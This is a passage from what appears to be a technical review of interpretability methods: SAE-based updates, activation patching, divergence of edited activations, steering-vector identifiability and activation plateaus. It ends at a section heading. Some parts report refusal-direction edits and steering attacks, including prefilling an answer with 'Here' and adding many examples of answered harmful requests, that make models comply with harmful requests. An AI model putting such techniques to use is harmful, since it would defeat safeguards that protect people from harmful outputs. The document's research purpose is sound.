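"Setting a feature to its natural value" is not a complete description of an experiment when the feature is an SAE latent. The encoder reads the latent's value from the residual stream, but the experimenter has to change the stream itself, and many different changes give the same reading. Che and Li compared two ways of writing the agreement features. The decoder update adds each feature's own direction, multiplied by the requested change in its value:

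$$r' = r + W_{dec}\,(a^* - a)$$

where $a$ and $a^*$ are the current and requested values, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the features' directions. Because the directions overlap, running the encoder again on $r'$ does not return exactly $a^*$. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to the stream after which the encoder does return the requested values, to within 0.001.

| | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
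|---|---|---|
| Installed | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removed | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescued | 0.877 | 0.560 |
| Pairs with the right verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
| Average error in the logit difference | 0.599 | 1.477 |

The update that matched the requested feature values more closely reproduced the behaviour less well than the decoder update. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output. Each site has about 25 features on average, while each activation has 512 numbers, so matching the feature values leaves most of the change to the stream undetermined. The decoder update at least moves the stream along the directions the SAE uses to reconstruct it.

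Both updates produced the right verb on nearly every pair, so counting right verbs would not have revealed the difference between them. Removal would not have revealed it either, because its two scores differ by no more than the uncertainty. Anyone who claims that a feature set is sufficient should therefore state the update rule, since without it 0.799 and 0.946 are equally legitimate answers.

The problem is easier to avoid for a dense direction, because one can set the projection directly. When Che and Li set the Llama direction's value through SAE decoders instead, the part of the change perpendicular to the direction was 75% as long as the whole change, compared with 0.5% when they set the projection directly.

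### One layer and one token

The entity tests edit one token in one layer, but a model can hold the same information in many places. The refusal direction, which served as a positive control for the dose study, illustrates this. Setting its projection at one layer and token to the average for prompts that the model answers lowered refusals by 6 points on 100 prompts, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. Installing the direction at that single site had raised refusals by 29 points, so a local edit can be enough to start a behaviour but far from enough to stop it.

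The removal score may be low because attention heads have already copied information about the entity to later tokens by layer 15. Removing the direction at the entity's own token would then have little effect, because the copies remain. Installation doesn't have this problem, since later layers can still read the new value and pass it on. If this happens in Llama, the low removal score is due to the site rather than the direction, and removing the direction at all tokens from the name onwards should have a much larger effect.

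### A misleading direction can pass all three tests

Copying only natural values prevents the excessively large changes of ordinary steering, but it does not rule out the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described. In their three-unit network, for example, a target input of 5 and a comparison input of 1 give a natural contrast of 4.

As in the earlier table, installing the value along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the state $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. Removing it changes the hidden state on the target from $(5, 0, 5)$ to $(3, -2, 5)$, and the output falls to $2 \cdot (-2) + 5 = 1$. For the rescue, suppose the early edit changes the input from 5 to 1. Restoring the projection is then the same patch as the installation, and the output returns to 5. All three fractions are 1, as they are for $h_3$, even though patching the mixed direction changes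 the output through the dormant unit $h_2$.

Che and Li edit the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such mixtures less likely than inside an MLP layer. They also acknowledge that a feature's natural values, combined with the rest of the activation, may not form a state that the model could reach. In the example, each projection that the patch copies comes from a real input, but no real input produces either $(3, -2, 5)$ or $(3, 2, 1)$.

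## Whether any input could produce the perturbed activation

Suppose that two coordinates of an activation each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on natural inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. Prompt A has the values (1.5, 1.5) and prompt B has (−1.5, −1.5). Copying only the first coordinate from A into B gives (1.5, −1.5). Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination is not. The difference between the two coordinates has a variance of

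$$\mathrm{Var}(x - y) = 1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0.9 = 0.2$$

and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.45. In the patched activation the difference is 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from its average of zero. Checking each coordinate against its own natural range would not reveal this.

In an analysis first published in November 2025, Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. In general, patching one coordinate at a time can build any combination of individually natural values, so patching always stays inside the natural set only if that set contains every such combination. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

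Subspace patching is the same operation in rotated axes. A patch along $v$ is therefore guaranteed to produce a natural activation only if every natural value along $v$ can occur with every natural version of the rest of the activation. Few features of text are independent enough to meet this condition.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of natural activations for the class that the edit aims at. They regard divergence as harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the researcher is making a claim about. Let $\psi$ be that computation, for instance all the later layers, and let $X$ be a set of activations. The behavioural null space is

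$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for all } x \in X\,\}$$

The null space of a single weight matrix is a special case.

Divergence can also be harmless because the edit stays on one side of a decision boundary. Suppose coordinates $a$ and $b$ are always equal on natural inputs, and later layers respond only to the sign of $b$. Copying $b$ from an input at (1, 1) into one at (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues present a case like this as an example of the behavioural null space, but their definition excludes it because the edit subtracts 2 from $b$, which would flip the sign at (1, 1). A test based on the definition can therefore wrongly flag a harmless edit.

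Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, or prepares a change of behaviour that appears only in some other context. To define such a dormant behavioural change, let $C_1$ be the contexts that the researcher tested and $C$ a larger set that includes them. The change $v$ has no effect in any context in $C_1$ but has one somewhere in $C$:

$$v \in \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C_1) \setminus \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C)$$

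Nobody can test every context, so an experiment cannot fully exclude this.

Grant and colleagues give an example that works like the two cancelling directions in the three-unit network. Two coordinates normally cancel, and copying only one of them creates an unnatural combination that flips the decision. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

They suggest projecting edited activations back onto the convex hull of the class's natural activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In their network with two inputs per class, adding the difference of means changed one answer through a hidden unit and the other through a unit that a real class A input also activates. After the projection, neither answer changed, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect.

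The calculation does not support that conclusion. Both edited activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two real class A activations. An average of natural activations can behave differently from all of them, and the network does not assign this midpoint to class A. The projection therefore removes the effect through the natural pathway as well as the effect through the hidden one.

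### How far common interventions diverge

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of means, passing activations through an SAE, and patching with a version of DAS. They compared edited and natural activations by the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this shows only that divergence is common, and does not invalidate the methods.

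The SAE result required only encoding an activation and decoding it again, without changing any latent. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. The distance was 2.60 between two samples of real activations and 6.91 between real activations and SAE reconstructions. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.198. An experimenter who changes a latent should therefore compare the result with the reconstruction without that change, or add only the change to the original activation.

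### Training an intervention to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. A counterfactual latent vector $h_{CL}$ is the average of natural activations that already have the values the patch should produce. If a patch should change the city to Paris and leave the language as English, one averages activations from English prompts about Paris. For a patched activation $\hat{h}$, the loss is

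$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

and training minimises $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term.

In the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, small values of $\epsilon$ lowered the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering the interchange accuracy. A patch can therefore succeed without all the divergence that DAS produces. The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. The original dataset had few, so Grant and colleagues generated matching inputs.

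They also trained with a version of the loss that omits the DAS objective and applies only to the directions that encode the variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, the distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The new directions also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, less divergence predicted better transfer, with an $R^2$ of 0.73. But the runs used different losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them. The loss also penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and its target is an average, so it has the weakness shown by the midpoint example.

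Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activations in the MLP layers after the edited site. They tested this on GPT-2's gender task with planted pathways whose units leave their natural range. The penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that actually carry gender. DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still came from the pathways.

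Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on a billion activations and used it to correct steered activations. They add noise to a steered activation and use the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the activation towards natural ones. This made the text more fluent for an equally strong steering effect. For an "evil" persona, a steering coefficient of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency score as 2.0 without it. Some of the damage from steering therefore seems to come from unnatural activations. But the diffusion model handles one token at a time, so it cannot detect an unnatural combination across tokens.

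### A proof that no prompt matches

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no real prompt can produce a steered activation exactly. This is a stricter test than how far the activation is from natural ones. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so it has finitely many prompts. Each prompt gives one activation per token and layer, and these isolated points leave almost all of the activation space empty.

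The main theorem concerns a difference-of-means vector $v$ that the experimenter adds at every token. Let $\tilde{r}_i$ be the steered activation at token $i$ of one prompt and $r'_k$ the natural activation at token $k$ of another. Over the random choice of the model's weights $\Theta$,

$$P_{\Theta}(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k) = 0$$

The proof requires an activation function, such as GELU, that equals its Taylor series around every point. The weights must start from a continuous random distribution and go through finitely many training steps. Each side of the contrast set needs at least two prompts, and the prompts must vary in length and in the tokens at each position. Chat-formatted prompts share template tokens, so they break the condition on tokens as stated, but a weaker condition appears to be enough for the proof.

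The main idea is to treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'_k - \tilde{r}_i \rVert^2$$

This function also equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so a single choice of weights with $g > 0$ is enough. When $i$ and $k$ differ, Mishra and colleagues set almost all the weights to zero, so that the model outputs only a vector for the token's position, $P_i$ or $P_k$. The two activations then differ by

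$$(1 - \zeta_k)\,P_k - (1 + \zeta_i)\,P_i$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the share of positive prompts with length $k$ minus the share of negative ones, and $\zeta_i$ is the same for length $i$. The difference is zero only if every positive prompt has length $k$ and every negative prompt has length $i$, which the assumptions exclude. Since there are finitely many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

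One could choose $v$ so that one steered activation matches a natural one. Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered and natural sequences would then almost surely differ at the next token.

### The search for matching prompts

They also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three chat models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered the models with vectors that made them stop refusing harmful requests or adopt an evil persona, and used ten prompts per vector. Their first search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, then moves to the next position. On natural activations, this recovered every original prompt. The correct token's distance from the target was close to zero, and about a tenth of the runner-up's or less. On steered activations, the search failed at the first token in every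 case because no token's activation came close to the target.

Taking the nearest token at each position usually gave back the original prompt, and the model then produced its unsteered response. This remained true at high steering strengths, so the steered activations had not moved towards those of another prompt.

That search considers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the question. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 32 or 64 examples often overcame the refusal, but the distance to the steered activations grew with the number of examples and was smallest with none. When told to copy the steered answer, this model reproduced it word for word, yet the activations still differed, so the same text can come from different internal states.

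### Whether an unreachable activation means an unused feature

Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude that a successful steering attack does not show that a user who can only type prompts could achieve the same result. One model, which its developers had trained against internal perturbations, complied with 91% of harmful requests under steering but with none when the attacker forced its answer to begin with "Here". In other models, forcing this word worked almost as well as steering, so text can produce the behaviour even when it cannot produce the steered activation.

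The theorem is much weaker evidence about whether a model uses a feature. It would also hold for a steering vector shrunk to a millionth of its length, which would hardly change the model's behaviour. If we required that some input produce exactly the edited activation, almost every edit would fail, even small edits to features that the model clearly uses.

Even patching a token's whole state would usually create a combination of activations that no prompt could produce. Mishra and colleagues build on a proof that different prompts almost surely give different activations, so a token's activation determines the whole prompt up to that token. After a typical patch, one token has an activation from prompt A while the tokens around it still have activations from prompt B. Installing and removing Che and Li's agreement features reproduced most of the natural contrast, but no prompt could produce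 those edited activations either.

Exact reachability is also a property of the whole activation, whereas whether the model uses a feature depends on how the feature's natural variation affects behaviour. An edited activation can be unreachable because it has an unusual value in a direction that doesn't affect any later layer.

A near match would be more informative. Suppose a real prompt gives activations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the edited ones, and the output score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in that region. The two scores then differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. If the edit changed the score by 3 and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the real prompt reproduces nearly the whole effect. Mishra and colleagues leave such approximate matches to future work. In their experiments, the nearest prompt they found behaved quite differently from the steered model, so it was not near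 enough in the directions that affect behaviour. But even a near match with the same behaviour would not prove that this feature produced that behaviour, because the real prompt also supplies the rest of the activation.

### Small patches that activate dormant pathways

Distance can also mislead in the other direction, because a patch can activate a dormant pathway without moving the activation very far. A patch along a unit vector $v$ moves prompt B's activation by $v\,v^\top\delta$, whose length cannot exceed that of the natural difference $\delta$. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove something stronger, that the patched activation always lies on the sphere that has the two natural activations at opposite ends of a diameter. This is because its distance from their midpoint is

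$$\left\lVert v\,v^\top\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta \right\rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert$$

for every $v$. Steering has no such limit.

The three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues shows that this limit protects against little. Its natural activations have the form $(x, 0, x)$, and the table shows patches from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$.

| Patch | Patched activation | Output | Distance moved | Distance to nearest natural activation |
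|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5.66 | 0 |
| $h_1$, disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2.83 |
| $h_3$, carries the input | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 2.83 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, mixed | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.83 | 2.45 |

Patching along the mixed direction activates the dormant unit $h_2$, but it moves the activation only half as far as the natural difference does. The result is also closer to a natural activation than the result of patching $h_3$, so any distance threshold that excluded the mixed patch would also exclude the $h_3$ patch.

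Tanyel and Ayvaz provide evidence from language models. At their off-route sites, DAS changed the output, but patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Every patch at these sites stayed on such a sphere. They compare the DAS effects to pernicious divergence.

### What a distance check can rule out

Liu and Chen used planted pathways that they could switch off to test distance as a check. Among interventions that produced the intended answer, they tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those that needed a planted pathway. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours. Averaged over configurations, both measures gave AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, both were below 0.5 in every model, so the interventions that needed a planted pathway tended to lie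 closer to natural activations than those that did not. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a pathway that favours the intended answer, while producing that answer without the pathway often needs a larger change.

Distance did better, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.84, when the test included failed interventions and the task was to identify which interventions a planted pathway had dominated. This task is easier but less useful, since researchers draw conclusions from the interventions that work.

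Grant and colleagues propose a check that also measures the effect of the divergence. It isolates the unnatural part of an edited activation, adds it to other natural activations, and counts it as harmful if any output changes by more than a set tolerance. Liu and Chen found that in a synthetic network the check wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless edits, compared with more than 90% for the distance measures. In language models, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

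Looking at later layers works better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP unit on natural prompts with the same answer. They then reran each intervention with these units held within those ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified misleading successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway's units left their ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

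In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged 49 of 154 successful edits on subject–verb agreement. The flagged edits used directions that Liu and Chen had trained with DAS while excluding the ordinary DAS direction and the main axis of variation. These edits lay 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as whole-state patches did, so distance can be a useful warning. They involved normally active neurons pushed beyond their range, not dormant units, and nobody knows whether the model ever decides this way without an edit.

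Showing that an edited activation is close to a natural one can rule out some dormant pathways. If the edited layer, taken across all tokens together, is within $\varepsilon$ of a natural one, and the layers in between magnify a change by at most a factor $K$, then the input to a later unit changes by at most $K\varepsilon$ times the norm of the unit's weights. The unit stays silent if natural inputs leave it further than that below its threshold. Some of Liu and Chen's planted units have almost no such margin, so ruling out pathways like these would require the edited activation to be almost indistinguishable from a natural one.

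## Whether a behaviour picks out one direction

Countless different steering vectors can produce the same intended behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always so, and that steering therefore cannot show which direction represents a concept. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the observations, and they argue that steering vectors fail this condition.

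### The null-space argument

Let $h$ be an activation with $d$ numbers and $o$ the logits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The Jacobian $J$ is the $V \times d$ matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For small steering strengths,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$ for every number $\beta$, so infinitely many vectors have the same linearised effect as $v$.

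The algebra is right, but the result requires a nonzero $v_0$ in the null space of $J$. That null space has $d - \mathrm{rank}(J)$ dimensions, so it contains only zero if $J$ has rank $d$. Venkatesh and Kurapath put $V$ at about 50,000 and $d$ at 2,000 to 8,000, so $J$ has more rows than columns and can have rank $d$. The MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, has fewer rows than columns, so its null space must contain nonzero vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath formally assume smoothness, varied prompts and a rank of at least 1. These assumptions do not rule out rank $d$, so the result does not follow from them alone.

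Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank of $J$ could be $d$ and rely on the effective rank, which counts only the singular values above a threshold, such as 1% of the largest. A singular value measures how strongly $J$ stretches vectors along one of its axes. Directions whose singular values fall below the threshold have weak but nonzero effects on the logits, and these effects grow with $\beta$.

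The ranks they report also come from a different matrix. They ran each model on 200 prompts and took the covariance of the activations, which had an effective rank of 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B ($d = 4096$) and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B ($d = 2048$). But 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would show no variation in at least 95% of the dimensions of any model as wide as Llama. The covariance measures the space in which activations vary, not the space that later layers respond to, and Venkatesh and Kurapath admit that they did not check whether the two coincide. If activations stay constant along a direction on 200 prompts, that direction may be disconnected, but it may equally be dormant, in which case adding it to a steering vector could change the output a lot.

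*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence for an approximate null space. It computes a linear map equivalent to a model's calculation on one prompt. These maps had extremely low effective rank in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. However, they start from the input embeddings rather than a middle layer, and they differ between prompts. Two steering vectors are equivalent in the argument's sense only if their difference has no effect on any prompt.

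The conclusion holds even without a null space if we only measure a behaviour. Suppose we score formality on 100 prompts. To first order, each score depends on the steering vector through one gradient. In Llama, the vectors orthogonal to all 100 gradients form a subspace of at least $4096 - 100 = 3996$ dimensions, and adding any vector from this subspace changes none of the scores to first order. The logits may still change, so equal behaviour scores are much weaker evidence than equal logits that two vectors do the same thing.

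How much the direction can vary without changing the behaviour depends on the intervention. A component at right angles to the gradients does not affect steering, but it can change how far a patch moves the activation, as the null-space part of the patched direction did in GPT-2. Two vectors that steer equally well can therefore give quite different results when patched.

### Five traits in two models

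Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they computed a difference of means from 50 contrastive pairs and added it at the middle layer. Classifiers scored the generated text. They compared two vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

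The main test compared $v$ with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $v$. Over 100 new prompts and ten random vectors per trait, the mean Cohen's $d$ was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent groups of 100 texts with no real difference between them would give about 0.11 by chance, so the scores for the two vectors look the same.

But we would also expect this result if each trait had exactly one direction. Suppose formality depends only on the projection on $v$. Adding $v_\perp$, which is orthogonal to $v$, would then change neither the projection nor the formality score. The test shows that steering tolerates an extra component. Testing whether there are many effective directions would require steering with $v_\perp$ alone. The perturbation may also have been small. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of $v$, and if it were 10,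 adding a unit vector would turn it by less than six degrees.

Their second test avoids the first problem because it compares $v$ with an independently obtained vector, the first principal component of the activations (the direction along which they vary most). The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's $d$ never exceeded 0.27. In the most extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and $d$ was 0.19.

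Either sentiment has several effective directions, or neither vector had much effect. Suppose only the component along $v$ matters and both vectors have the same length. If $v$ shifts sentiment by $x$ standard deviations, the other vector shifts it by $-0.54x$. The gap is then $1.54x$, so a gap of 0.19 makes $x$ about 0.12, a very weak effect. Comparing each steered output with the unsteered output would show which is true, but Venkatesh and Kurapath give no Cohen's $d$ for that comparison. They do say the vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction.

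Some of their other results fit less well. With 50 random vectors per trait, the mean Cohen's $d$ for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama, above their own threshold. In a test of different kinds of prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the prompts most like those used to build the vectors. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance, but higher variance would make $d$ smaller, because the standard deviation is in the denominator.

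An appendix does compare steered with unsteered output, using next-token logits instead of trait scores and a $v_\perp$ of the same length as $v$. Its table gives the distance between the two sets of logits for some of the traits.

| Model and trait | Steering with $v$, compared with no steering | Adding $v_\perp$ to $v$, compared with $v$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
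| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |

Across all five traits, adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as adding the steering vector did in Qwen, and 0.54 to 0.84 times as far in Llama. These ratios would be close to zero if the orthogonal vectors lay mostly in a null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that adding $v_\perp$ moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length, which they interpret as a sign that orthogonal changes are less disruptive. But the replacement removes $v$ as well as adding the random vector, so it moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding $v_\perp$ does. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

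They suggest that the trait scores stay the same while the logits change because steering is like a steady wind and the orthogonal vector is like turbulence, which may have similar energy but pushes the text in no consistent direction. This is plausible, but it means that $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ are not equivalent by the paper's own definition, which requires the same output for every prompt and strength. The experiments support the claim that trait scores do not distinguish these vectors, but they do not establish how many separate directions can produce a trait.

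### Activation plateaus

The way the network responds to small perturbations might single out a direction even if behaviour scores cannot. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2 Small's last-token activation towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a randomly generated activation, the output began to change immediately. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions emerge during training and become more distinct in larger models.

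Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, gradually moved an activation in GPT-2 Large from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then switched abruptly to the second's. Each layer flattened these plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundaries.

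These spikes make a Jacobian at an unedited activation a limited guide to the effects of steering. A direction may seem almost disconnected from the output there because the activation is on a plateau, but a longer push along it may cross a boundary and change the output. Such a direction would be dormant on inputs whose activations never reach the boundary.

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than an activation has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. To compute with these features, a network would need to suppress small disturbances spread over many features while still responding to a change concentrated in one. Pushing an activation along a feature direction should therefore move it off the plateau sooner than pushing it in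 a random direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel found early support for this prediction, using the difference between two real activations as a crude substitute for a feature. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that the choice of random directions for comparison matters a great deal. For example, SAE reconstruction errors no longer had a suspiciously large effect on the output when compared with a better baseline.

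### A test for feature-specific error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with difference-of-means directions. They rotated activations from short web texts at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Activations left the plateau at smaller angles with the wealth and gender directions than with random directions. At every angle, each direction had a larger effect than the random baseline on at least 63% of the texts.

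Greater sensitivity does not yet make a direction special, since a network could respond strongly throughout a whole plane. The main test therefore compares two directions with mixtures of them. It models the response to a perturbation $u$ as

$$R(u) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i^\top u\rvert^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate directions, the weights $w_i$ measure the network's sensitivity to each, and $F$ is some function of the total. Rescale the two directions so that a push of size 1 along either one leaves the plateau. An equal mixture gives each of them a share of $r/\sqrt{2}$ of a push of size $r$, so it leaves the plateau when

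$$2\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^p = 1, \qquad r = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, this gives $r = 1$, and the mixture works as well as either direction alone. With a larger $p$, the mixture needs a stronger push, and the ratio approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows without limit. An exponent of 2 also cannot provide the error correction that superposition requires. The response then depends on a matrix with at most as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot respond more strongly to a larger number of features than to everything else.

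Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted $p$ to many pairs of directions of each type:

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means, 33 concepts and languages | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| trained to have a large effect on later activations | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| averages of random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
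| principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

In the most important control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made each direction by randomly pairing activations from web text, subtracting within each pair, and averaging 30 differences. The calculation is the same as for a contrastive direction, but the pairs do not share a concept. The exponent stays near 2, so the subtraction alone does not produce the effect. This resolves much of the concern about baselines that had weakened the 2024 result.

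The contrastive result held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It also held for other layers, thresholds and measures of the response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.42$, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6% stronger than either direction alone.

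A toy model suggests that the true exponent might be higher. The model is a two-layer network that removes noise from its input, with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features. Because its features are known, the researchers could test them directly, and they found exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in language models. Contrastive directions that only approximate a language model's features could therefore hide a stronger preference. However, the toy network uses the activation function $\tanh^3$, which is almost flat around zero, so it suppresses small signals by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact exponents from the toy model.

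### Conflicting evidence on SAE latents

The exponent of 2.28 suggests that SAE latents are special directions for the network, but earlier work on GPT-2 gave less support to this. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents and found that they lacked plateaus like those around real activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that the effect of an SAE direction depended on the autoencoder, and was larger for autoencoders with fewer latents active at once.

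These results need not contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. A combination of latents can lack something that real activations have, even if each latent points along a real feature. The exponent also doesn't measure how far activations must be pushed along a latent to leave the plateau, because the fit divides by that distance for each direction. Two fairly insensitive latents can therefore still have an exponent above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested only the 33 most active latents of one autoencoder in one model, so their average may not hold for a typical latent.

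### Basins and the limits of a linear account

Plateaus might reflect a general robustness instead of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise this possibility, in which the network pulls activations back towards a curved surface where natural ones lie. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give evidence for something like this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. Between two natural activations they usually found a barrier, a region where the layers push nearby points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tended to share a single basin. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

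If basins matter, a steering vector may work because it moves the activation into the right region, and vectors with quite different directions could move it into the same region. Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to choose the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the basin for the target language. When steering from English to Chinese, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese ones by 4%, compared with a fixed strength. The improvement is evidence that the regions affect behaviour, but it does not show that only one direction leads to them.

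### What special treatment says about use

An exponent above 2 shows that the later layers respond more readily to a direction than to its mixtures with others, which a difference of means alone does not show. But the test measures the response to values that the experimenter inserts. One of the 33 directions represents Haskell code, and the perturbed texts were ordinary web text, so that direction is presumably dormant on most of them. A dormant direction can still have a high exponent, so the test cannot replace copying natural values between matched inputs.

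The test cannot rule out disconnected components either. If a feature direction $f$ is mixed equally with a disconnected direction $c$, only $1/\sqrt{2}$ of each push goes into $f$, so the push has to be $\sqrt{2}$ times as strong to leave the plateau. The fit divides by this longer distance, so the exponent is the same as for $f$. Rotating towards a random direction lowers the exponent because a random direction contains small parts of many other features, whereas $c$ does not.

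In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for the directions with the highest exponent and found some that do not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is "necessary but not sufficient" for a feature. Calling it necessary assumes that the network corrects errors feature by feature, which is the hypothesis under test.

### Matching a claim to its intervention

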